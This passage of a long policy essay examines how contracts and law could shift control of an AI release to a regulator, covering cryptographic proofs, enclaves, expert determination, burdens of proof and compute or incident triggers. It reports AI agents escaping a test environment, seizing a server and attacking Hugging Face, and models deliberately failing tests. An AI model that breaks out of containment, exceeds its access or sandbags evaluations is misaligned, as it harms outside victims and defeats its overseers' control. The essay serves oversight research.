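For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, this check takes about 50 million multiplications, while redoing the whole calculation takes about 69 billion. The arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is about two billion, a wrong C has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing the check.

A full proof applies similar checks to the entire run. The developer commits to the weights and all the intermediate results before it learns which random checks it must pass. It masks its answers with more random numbers so they don't reveal the weights. The random checks can come from a hash of the commitments, so the judge can verify the finished proof months later without the developer's help.

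*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies such proofs to evaluations. The developer publishes the model's outputs on a test, the fingerprint of its weights, and a proof that this model produced those outputs. A further proof can cover the scoring, so that only the final score becomes public. The method worked on small models, but the toolkit it used can't handle large ones. *NanoZK* (2026) reports that on a machine with 64 GB of memory, the toolkit could only handle networks up to 512 numbers wide. Models with billions of parameters are usually several thousand wide.

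These proofs hide the model from the testers, but the developer still sees the test because it has to run the model on it. The testers can keep the tasks secret until the developer has committed to the model's weights. That protects the current test, but the developer can train its next model on the tasks, so the testers can probably use them only once.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, can keep both secrets. It is a sealed area of a processor whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs there. The chip hashes the software loaded into the enclave and uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement identifying that software, called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

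Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out how to run an evaluation this way. With the commitments added, a simple question-and-answer test would go as follows:

1. The developer commits to its weights, and the testers commit to their questions and scoring software.
2. The enclave starts from public software that both sides have inspected, and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement linking the key to that software.
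3. Both sides check the statement, encrypt their files so that only the enclave can read them, and send them in.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints and runs the test. It keeps the model and the scoring software in a sandbox so that neither can tamper with the rest of the process.
5. The enclave releases a single score. The chip signs a statement that ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

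The judge compares these fingerprints with the ones she received at the start. She no longer has to decide whose witness is telling the truth about the score, but she must trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the test on different manufacturers' chips would let each party choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one of those chips could then leak the model or the questions.

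Google DeepMind has let outsiders test a commercial model, a version of Gemini Flash Lite, in an enclave on graphics chips. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the test on August 27 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators were AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. They used unreleased prompts and couldn't see the model's weights, while Google couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Anthropic and AISI tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2.

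Google wanted to prevent inflated scores from models that had already seen the questions. Keeping the questions secret also stops a developer from training its model to fail them. The pilot is good evidence that a developer and a government institute can agree to such a test, though Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and the announcement gives no scores or costs.

### What these methods cost

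In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, a compressed model with 8 billion parameters produced 1.84 tokens per second in an enclave. An uncompressed version produced 202 tokens per second on a graphics chip without an enclave. They put the cost of 100,000 tokens at $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 on the graphics chip. Most of the slowdown came from using ordinary processors, which produced only 2.04 tokens per second even without the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

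The version in the enclave also answered fewer general-knowledge questions correctly (51.4 per cent, against 58.9 for the full model), mainly because of the compression and a shorter context. With a threshold of 55 per cent, the enclave would have produced a genuine signature on a score below the threshold, even though the full model scored above it.

Zero-knowledge proofs used to be far too slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388.3 seconds for one run of a 7-billion-parameter model using zkLLM, a 2024 system. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It handles about 110 tokens per second for a 400-billion-parameter model on one H100 graphics chip, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference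 prototype for MoE models* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model for about 6.4 cents. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

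| System | Model | Speed | Overhead | Keeps weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave on ordinary processors | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens per second | About 48 times the price of a graphics chip | Yes, if the chip is sound |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which about 17 billion are active for each token | About 110 tokens per second | About 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Yes, apart from possible timing leaks |
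| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 44 tokens per second | 41 to 50 times the computing time, across the models tested | No |

A judge can check a FlashProve proof for a 1,024-token request in about 17 seconds without a graphics chip. However, FlashProve reveals the model's architecture, which Anthropic would not show even to the METR staff working inside the company. Anthropic also will not guarantee that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, so a developer about to lose control could contest a result on that basis.

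### What the signature leaves out

At best, the judge learns which model was tested, in which harness, on which test, and what it scored. If the developer claims that somebody left a password in the instructions, the testers can show her the instructions and she can check them against the fingerprint. But a test that stopped every attempt too early would produce an equally valid signature, and the signature doesn't show whether the tasks resemble a real attack.

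A score alone can leave out much about the run. A judge who received only a signed time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, wouldn't know how much it depended on the rule for handling cheating. To provide those details, the contract could have the enclave encrypt the full record and give the judge the key. The parties would still have to register every run beforehand, because a developer could stop a sealed test before it published an unwelcome score.

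### Is the tested model the one on sale?

A developer could have a weak model tested and then release a stronger one. The fingerprint offers a way to catch this. In South and colleagues' proposed scheme, a customer or auditor can pick an answer the developer has already given and demand proof that the tested model produced it. The developer has to prove only the answers that someone challenges.

If a fraction s of answers comes from another model, k random challenges catch at least one of them with probability

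1 − (1 − s)^k

If the developer substituted 5 per cent of answers, 60 challenges would detect it about 95 per cent of the time. A developer that had replaced the model for everybody would fail the first challenge. But these challenges can't detect a stronger model that the developer uses only inside the company.

Ordinary models' computations are hard to prove because they use rounded decimal arithmetic, and the results can vary with the software and with how many requests the chip handles at once. FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the run of a converted model that uses only whole numbers. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the converted model's preferred tokens and found none that matched at every position. An honest developer that served the ordinary model would therefore fail a strict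 challenge. The developer could sell the converted version instead, or the parties could accept a looser match, but a looser match would make substitution easier to hide.

The conversion may not reduce a model's ability much. Solberg found that it changed two newer models' scores in general knowledge and school mathematics by less than two percentage points. A change of that size could still decide a close case, so the contract should require testers to score the same version that customers will use.

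A regulator that already has the weights can use checks that need less computation. *TOPLOC* records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity while it answers, and someone with a copy of the model can check whether the fingerprint matches. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. However, it provides statistical evidence rather than proof, and the regulator in the launch dispute couldn't run the check because the developer refuses to share the weights.

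The developer could also serve the model from an enclave. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave loads weights only if their fingerprint matches the audited one. It sends each reply with a signed statement that names the model, its test score, the question and the answer. Anthropic has published an early sketch of serving models from attested machines, but says it is too soon to know what features might result, and it hasn't announced plans to use FlashProve in its products.

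A released product can behave differently from the tested one even if the weights are identical. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses a feature, disclosed by Anthropic when it released Fable in June, that would silently make the model perform worse if a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop leading AI systems. A developer could switch on a similar filter for hacking tasks during a test and remove it before launch, without changing the weights. The fingerprint therefore has to cover the filters, hidden instructions and tools as well as the weights.

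Fingerprints are also too strict for routine maintenance, because even the smallest update produces a new one. Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this by having an enclave compress the model and sign a statement linking the old fingerprint to the new one. That proves where the compressed model came from, but not that its abilities stayed the same. The contract has to specify which updates require a new test, or the developer would need the regulator's approval for every minor fix.

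### Agents and networks

The clause about the replica network is harder to verify than a list of questions because the model sends commands to other machines and acts on their replies. A proof of the model's computation could show that the model chose a certain command after receiving the message "access denied", but not that the login server sent that message. If the testers ran the replica network on their own servers and signed every reply, the judge could check both the model's commands and the replies.

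The length of such attacks is another obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, and Sable has proved sequences of up to 16,384. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated corporate attack. At its present speed, FlashProve would need about ten and a half days on one H100 to prove an attempt of that length, even if it could handle the context. A developer could spread the work over many chips, so the context limit is probably the more serious problem. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a preprint, proposes a way to cover hidden prompts, tool calls and conversations with several turns, but some of the models it reports results for have only 0.6 billion parameters.

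Proving a random sample of steps would take less computation than proving every step, and it works well against a developer that has replaced the whole model. But a developer that wants a single attack to fail may need to alter only one crucial command, and a sample of 1 per cent of the steps would miss that change 99 times in 100.

An enclave avoids the extra computation of proving each step, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues noted that enclaves on graphics chips could not yet span several chips, as the largest models require. An enclave also makes a hacking test harder to supervise because it prevents people from seeing inside. If the developer's staff can't read the model's commands, they may not notice an escape until another company reports it. An enclave doesn't by itself stop a model from escaping, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face in July. The enclave's software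 should therefore allow connections only to the replica network, and somebody outside should watch the traffic and be able to cut it off.

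## Who should decide that the trigger has been met, and who must prove it?

A sealed test can prove a model's score, but someone still has to decide whether the evidence meets the trigger. In the launch dispute, a judge who knows little about hacking has three weeks to decide. The contract can spare her most of this work by making the trigger a named expert's certification that the model can take over the replica network, rather than the capability itself.

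The judge then has to check only that the right person signed the certificate, that it covers the right model, and that it answers the question in the contract, not whether the expert was right. Loans rely on a similarly simple fact. Creditors gain decision rights when a firm defaults, as Hart notes, and a missed payment is usually easy to prove. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on that event.

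### Experts, arbitrators and judges

Lawyers call this expert determination. Companies often use it for questions that an accountant or engineer can answer, such as the value of a business's stock on the day of its sale. The parties could also choose arbitration, in which private arbitrators act much like judges, or go to court. The table gives the usual position in English and American law, although contracts and courts vary.

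| | Expert determination | Arbitration | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A specialist the parties choose | Arbitrators the parties choose, often lawyers | A judge, who hears expert witnesses |
| Usual time | Weeks | Months, or more than a year | Often years, though a judge can freeze a release within days |
| Procedure | Whatever the contract provides; the expert may investigate alone | Both sides must get a fair hearing | Full rules of evidence |
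| Grounds of challenge | Fraud, bias or answering the wrong question; sometimes an obvious error | Bias, an unfair procedure or exceeding the arbitrators' powers; rarely a mistake | Appeal on the law and, within limits, the facts |

Expert determination is fast partly because there is little room to challenge it. Suppose the expert certifies that the model took over the network, but overlooks a password left in the instructions. She answered the question she was given, though wrongly, so the certificate probably stands unless the contract allows challenges for obvious mistakes. If she accidentally tested last month's version, the certificate is invalid because it concerns a different model. Under these rules, a developer might reasonably refuse to let one person's judgment decide a major release, and a panel of three that gives written reasons may be easier to agree on.

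Arbitration is better suited to disputes about what the contract means, such as whether an update counts as a new model. It is also easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. A regulator with only an expert's certificate would have to sue for breach of contract. The parties can send the question of capability to an expert and everything else to arbitrators. Their contract should name a substitute expert, set a deadline, and let the expert decide on the available evidence if the developer withholds the model. Otherwise, refusing access would be the developer's easiest way to keep control.

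A certificate is less decisive when a law, rather than a contract, transfers control. A developer can usually ask a court to review whether a regulator acted lawfully, as it could with a final order under the FRONTIER Act, and a regulator may not be allowed to delegate its decision to a private expert.

### The committees that decide whether a default has happened

Credit derivatives show how such a system works when large sums depend on it. In a credit default swap, which resembles insurance, the buyer pays a regular fee and the seller pays out if a named company or government fails to honor its debts. Many contracts can refer to the same company, so they need a single ruling on whether it has defaulted. Since 2009, committees of banks and investors have made these rulings.

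According to *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults*, a key decision by the committees that rule on credit default swaps needs the support of 80 per cent of voting members. If they fall short, an external panel decides. The committees publish how each member voted. Members must trade a minimum amount of these swaps, so they may be voting on whether their own firms get paid, and they cannot recuse themselves. The designers accepted these conflicts of interest because they wanted people who understood the product, and they expected the conflicts to balance since every swap has a buyer and a seller. Since 2016, a firm's delegates have had to be independent of business lines such as credit trading, but they may still know which result would profit the firm.

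Simon Firth, a partner at the law firm Linklaters, reviewed the committees in 2024. Most of the regulators he spoke to named conflicts of interest as their main concern, and he agreed that they were the greatest risk to the process. He proposed adding up to three independent members, tightening compliance rules and letting a simple majority refer a question to a panel of independent lawyers.

The committees have seldom failed to reach 80 per cent. That is encouraging, but many defaults are easy to recognize because the company files publicly for bankruptcy. A panel on AI capability would probably face a hard question every time the answer mattered. The committees' balance of interests wouldn't carry over well to such a panel either. If the developer and the regulator each chose five of its ten members, eight votes would require at least three members to side against whoever appointed them,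 and the external panel would decide most disputes. Employees of other AI companies would have the expertise, but their firms would profit from a rival's delay and might fear setting a precedent for their own models.

The committees' rules also determine who can start a case. At least one voting member must currently agree to consider a question, and if none does by the end of the second business day, the question counts as rejected. Linklaters' *Proposed Amendments to the ISDA Credit Derivatives Determinations Committee Rules* (2026), a March draft, would make acceptance automatic for certain widely traded names. A capability contract needs a similar rule, because a developer that could stop the expert from considering its model would never lose control of it.

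The law firm Ashurst explains that until 2025, only the committees could amend their own rules. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry body, then proposed a separate governance committee of 15 to 20 senior market participants. ISDA (2025) said this committee would not take part in decisions on defaults and could not make rule changes that might affect a live case. A rule change would need 80 per cent of its votes, according to IFR's *ISDA proposes independent committee for CDS panels* (2025). The governance committee's charter appeared in July 2025.

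The March draft would weaken this separation. It would let the committee deciding a live case change the rules for that case by an 80 per cent vote, usually after a week of public comment. This power would cover, among other matters, anything "in the general interest of the market". Under a capability contract, a panel with that power could change the threshold after seeing the score, although some flexibility is useful when a case raises an unforeseen problem.

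### Can penalties make the parties tell the truth?

In theory, the parties don't need an expert if both already know whether the model is dangerous. *Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) shows how a sequence of reports, challenges and penalties can reveal what both parties know, even when a court cannot check it. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) applies the idea to parties who cannot describe future events. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) explains that such parties can still foresee their possible gains and losses, so they can agree on a procedure now and fill in the description later.

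A simple version for the developer and the regulator might go as follows:

1. The developer reports that its model is safe or dangerous. If it reports "dangerous", the regulator takes control.
2. If the developer reports "safe", the regulator can accept the report and leave the developer in control. It can also challenge the report, and the developer then owes a fine of $1 billion whatever happens next.
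3. After a challenge, the developer can keep control by accepting full liability for any harm the model causes, or it can give up control.
4. If the developer accepts liability, the regulator owes $1 billion too, and both fines go to a third party. If the developer gives up control, the regulator receives the developer's fine.

Suppose control is worth $500 million to the developer, and the expected harm is $20 million from a safe model and $2 billion from a dangerous one. A developer with a dangerous model would give up control rather than accept liability, so the regulator would profit from challenging a false report. The developer would therefore admit the danger at the start and avoid the fine. A developer with a safe model would accept liability, so the regulator would lose $1 billion by challenging that developer's report. Both sides tell the truth, nobody pays a fine, and the judge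 never has to assess the model.

The fines and the liability only work, though, if those who owe them actually pay. A developer that would go bankrupt after a catastrophe can accept liability for $2 billion of harm without expecting to pay it all, and taxpayers pay a fine on a public regulator.

Bargaining can also undo the penalties. If the regulator challenges a safe model, the two sides stand to lose $2 billion between them, so they would rather agree to drop the challenge. If they share the saving equally, the false challenge costs the regulator nothing. Tirole describes a similar problem with a contract that pays an inventor only if the buyer accepts the invention. The buyer can reject a valuable invention and then bargain for a lower price. If they split the gains equally, the inventor cannot secure more than half of the invention's value.

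*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) raises a deeper objection. It shows that very small differences in what each party knows can prevent the honest outcome. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, each side has its own test that is right 99 per cent of the time, and developers honestly report their results. The regulator's test indicates danger, but the developer reports "safe". One test must be wrong, and the regulator cannot tell which because they are equally accurate. The chance that the model is dangerous is still one in ten, as it would be if both tests were right 99.9 per cent of the time.

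After a challenge, the developer would reach the same estimate and expect about $218 million of harm. That is less than control is worth, so it would accept the liability, and the regulator would owe $1 billion. The regulator therefore doesn't challenge. But if regulators don't challenge here, a developer whose test shows danger can report "safe" without penalty. Once regulators expected such lies, they would start challenging again, so the parties never settle into honest reporting.

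People also lie under these schemes more often than the theory predicts. In experiments by Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), lying was common even when both sides had perfect information, and more common when there was a little uncertainty. A developer and a regulator who use different harnesses and token budgets face much larger differences, so an expert's certificate is probably the safer choice.

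### Shown, or not ruled out

The expert needs to know what to do when the evidence is unclear. If the contract transfers control only when somebody shows that the model is dangerous, the developer stays in charge in doubtful cases. If it transfers control unless somebody rules the danger out, the regulator takes charge in those cases.

Who carries the burden of proof affects how well the developer tests. If the regulator has to show that a model is dangerous, the developer can benefit from testing lightly and keeping few records. Light testing doesn't help a developer that has to rule danger out, because it needs convincing evidence to keep control over deployment. The developer can also usually produce the evidence more easily than the regulator, because it has the model, the engineers and the computing power.

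Scoring rules can also impose a burden of proof. In biology tests, OpenAI counts a model's refusal to answer as a success, so that safety training doesn't hide what the model knows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this raised Astra's score on a set of virology questions from 55.8 to 63.1 per cent, against a warning level of 31, and its score on a test of laboratory protocols from 41.4 to 45.4, against a level of 54. The rule didn't change whether either score reached its warning level, but it could have if a score had been just below.

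### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI's treatment of Astra's hacking ability shows how much time can separate the two standards. Under the company's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

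On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had. If these findings had decided when authority transferred, a regulator would have gained control on August 7 under a rule that transfers authority unless danger is ruled out, and 25 days later under a rule that transfers it only if danger is shown.

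OpenAI acted on the weaker finding. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. Monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by roughly 20 per cent. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks, partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

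The later finding rested on much stronger evidence. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public test of writing exploits, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and exploited a different one. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 recent flaws, and its experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system. The experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break the official version. The attack on the operating system took up to 12 hours.

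A developer about to lose control could have contested even this. It could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems, and that OpenAI's experts had not tested flaws of every severity. OpenAI concluded that the evidence as a whole met the threshold, which seems sensible given how difficult the two targets were. But OpenAI kept the release decision either way, so it had less reason to dispute the wording.

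Neither announcement names the person who decided. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a person he designates makes all final decisions. The company's leadership appoints the members of the internal advisory group and can decide without them. The board can reverse leadership's decisions.

The same framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI continued some work on Astra in August, and could argue that the halt did not yet apply because it had not determined that the model was Critical. By the time it made that determination, it considered its new safeguards sufficient, and it released Astra two days later, on September 3. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a small group of testers would be the first to get the model's most advanced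 hacking abilities. A regulator with deployment authority might have accepted the same release plan, but it could also have asked for more time to test the safeguards.

### How much should the developer have to disprove?

The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, leaving the developer in control has an expected loss of pL, where L is the loss from releasing a dangerous model. Moving control has an expected loss of (1 − p)W, where W is the loss from withholding a safe one. Control should therefore move when

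p > W / (W + L)

In the earlier illustration, L was 100 and W was 5, so control should move once the chance of danger exceeds about 4.8 per cent. Ordinary civil cases use a standard of more than 50 per cent. Under that standard, the developer would stay in charge of a model with a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous. The expected loss would be 40, compared with 3 if control moved.

If one model in ten is dangerous, the regulator would need at least 31 passes on the 50-task test to meet the civil standard, which requires showing that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous. Under the 4.8 per cent standard, the developer would keep control with 23 passes or fewer. The expected loss is about 8.1 under the civil standard and 3.0 under the 4.8 per cent standard. These figures support putting the burden on the developer, and most developers of safe models could meet it.

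Testing may not be able to rule the danger out completely. In the earlier example, some dangerous models failed every test on purpose, and about 1.1 per cent of the apparently safe models were still dangerous. A developer could meet a standard that allowed up to 4.8 per cent. If a release might do ten times as much harm, the standard would fall to about 0.5 per cent, and no amount of this kind of testing could meet it.

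A weak model could still pass if it failed at tasks much easier than the attack. But once models could do those easier tasks, the regulator would gain control of every new model, whether or not it was dangerous. The developer would then have little reason to test carefully, since no result could prevent the transfer. Parties who think the possible harm justifies this should give the regulator permanent authority over the most capable models, to avoid arguing about each one.

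In most other cases, a contract should state how much doubt is acceptable instead of using the words "cannot rule out". An expert cannot calculate the chance of danger exactly, but she can estimate whether it is nearer to 1 per cent or 20 per cent. The contract could also let a preliminary finding like the one of August 7 transfer control for a fixed period, such as four weeks, while the expert completes her tests. It must then specify who keeps control if she hasn't finished by the end of that period, or one side will benefit from delaying her.

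### Setting the standard and applying it

The person who decides whether a model meets the standard shouldn't be able to adjust the standard to get a particular result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that, under the June executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the process to catch mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* also asks who will learn the evaluations' conclusions.

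The criticism may overstate the director's power. In *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, the law firm Wiley interprets the order to mean that the Treasury, the NSA and CISA set the threshold together, and that the NSA director designates the models after consulting other officials. The NSA would still take part in both decisions.

The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centers as independent assessors. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do when they authorize cloud services that outside assessors have checked. The federation accepts that the extra step would take time and resources.

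This would help catch errors in the tests, but it wouldn't separate the two roles, because the agencies would still set the standard and apply it. The centers would also be less independent of the government than of developers, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint them. That matters less while developers can decline to take part. But if an adverse determination gave the government control over a release, the developer would want at least one assessor that the government had not chosen.

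There is a reasonable case for a single official who decides in secret. One person can act within hours, and everybody knows whom to blame for a bad decision. Dividing the work can cause delay, and CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank, calls the order's three-agency structure a "three-headed hydra". The NSA may also know which weaknesses foreign intelligence services are exploiting. Publicly explaining why a model is dangerous could reveal those weaknesses or show criminals which model is worth stealing.

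These are good reasons to keep the tasks and some of the evidence secret, and perhaps to let one person make an urgent decision, but that person doesn't also have to set the threshold. Another body could set it before testing begins and give a court its cryptographic fingerprint. If a developer later disputed the determination, a judge with security clearance could check whether the official had used the same threshold, and an assessor with clearance could review the tests without publishing them.

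## Would other signals, or weaker rights, work better?

The judge in the launch dispute has a hard job, partly because the contract's trigger is an ability that nobody can observe directly, and partly because her answer decides who controls the release. The parties could base the trigger on something easier to establish, such as the amount of computing used in training, a harmful incident or a missing report. They could also keep the capability test but use it to transfer a smaller right.

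### Counting the computing

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone with the developer's records can work it out from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, if each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 of them reach 10^26 in a little over three months. The developer knows roughly what the total will be before training begins, and a judge could check it against invoices and electricity bills.

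The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26, as did a since-revoked US executive order. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and only a few models exceed the state's threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. On those estimates, GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeds the EU threshold, but GPT-5, one of the strongest models of 2025, falls below California's.

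Either compute threshold will become a less reliable sign of a model's abilities as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then in a little over three years a model trained with 10^25 operations could match one that needs 10^26 today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can copy abilities from one model into another with much less computing, and that fine-tuning typically takes under 1 per cent of the computing used in the original training.

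*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that all the main thresholds ignore computing used after training, which also affects what a model can do. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers once might require only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. He doesn't measure that ratio, but AISI's finding that Mythos Preview never finished the simulated corporate attack on a small token budget also suggests that computing after training matters.

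Officials could revise the threshold as it becomes outdated, but California made that difficult. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers SB 53 covers. Instead, the state's technology department sends the Legislature recommendations every year.

Ansari concludes that training compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine more closely. That seems right, and it is roughly how the EU uses it. But a model's training compute would be a poor reason to take the release decision away from its developer.

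### Waiting for an incident

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was strong but late evidence of their hacking ability. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents get onto the internet through a server that supplies software packages; around this time an internal team notices some forbidden access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity; they advise that the evaluation need not stop |
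| July 5 | After another alert, staff find that agents have administrator control of the server, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Hacking evaluations resume |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces the link |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model that did most of the work |
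| August 18 | OpenAI announces that it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks |

If a contract had transferred control to a regulator whenever a developer's model attacked another company, the regulator could not have taken over before July 20, a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face didn't know which model was responsible when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attack was linked to OpenAI partly because OpenAI found stolen credentials among its agents' files and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

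An outside victim makes an incident harder to hide. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and OpenAI could not have altered those records. But if the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the company would have held all the evidence and had a reason not to examine it closely.

A trigger based on warning signs could have taken effect on June 27 or July 5, before the attack. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. But the signals were harder to interpret at the time, and a contract that transferred control after every breach of a test environment might punish developers for one badly configured server.

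Existing law requires much more than a warning sign. SB 53 makes developers report four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which involve actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain how a developer could contest each part of that definition. A state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local.

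Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has since asked California to make developers monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. A reporting duty in those words would have covered the July attack without requiring proof that a model meant to deceive anyone.

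On November 18, a panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The shorter deadline would have made no difference for the attack itself, since OpenAI went public a day after finding the link. If the reporting duty had covered the June 27 alert, officials would have had a report by June 29, twelve days before the break-in began. In this case, the definition of an incident matters more than the deadline.

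Incidents are also weaker evidence about a product than about the models involved. The July agents ran without the safeguards that customers' models have. OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In OpenAI's simulated test based on the episode, GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. Both results come from the developer, but they suggest why one model's attack shouldn't automatically determine who controls its successor.

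### Missing tests and late reports

A contract could also transfer a right when the developer misses the deadline for a required step, such as running a test, filing a report or admitting the regulator's inspectors. The judge would only need to check whether the developer took the step on time. SB 53 works partly like this, because the state can seek penalties for missing documents.

Such a breach is very weak evidence of danger, since a careful developer may file a report late for a harmless model and the developer of a dangerous one may file everything on time. Even a procedural breach can be hard to prove if the duty is vague. Fortune (2026) reports that a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied this and pointed to ambiguous wording in its own framework.

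Procedural triggers are still valuable because they protect the test. Arnold and Llerena warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, companies have an incentive to skip them or do them badly. A contract can remove the incentive to skip them by making a missing test a reason for inspection.

The Californian panel proposed an emergency power that would let state officials order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The danger would still be open to dispute, but the refusal would be easy to establish if officials had asked in writing and set a deadline.

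| Signal | Accuracy | Resistance to manipulation | Ease of checking | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Fairly good for hacking, weaker for biology | Poor if the developer tests alone | Requires records and access | Good if testing starts well before launch |
| Training compute | Poor and declining | Moderate; a developer can train less and spend more on each answer | Good | Very good |
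| Incident | Strong for the models involved | Good if there is an outside victim | Moderate; attribution can take time | Poor; the harm has usually begun |
| Missing procedure | Very poor | Good, though a developer can comply carelessly | Very good if the duty is precise | Good |

None of the alternatives is accurate enough to replace the test as a reason for transferring the release decision to the regulator, but they could justify giving the regulator a weaker right.

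### Five rights of increasing strength

The counterparty's rights can range from receiving a report to running the whole release.

| Right | What the counterparty can do | Cost if the model is safe | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|---|
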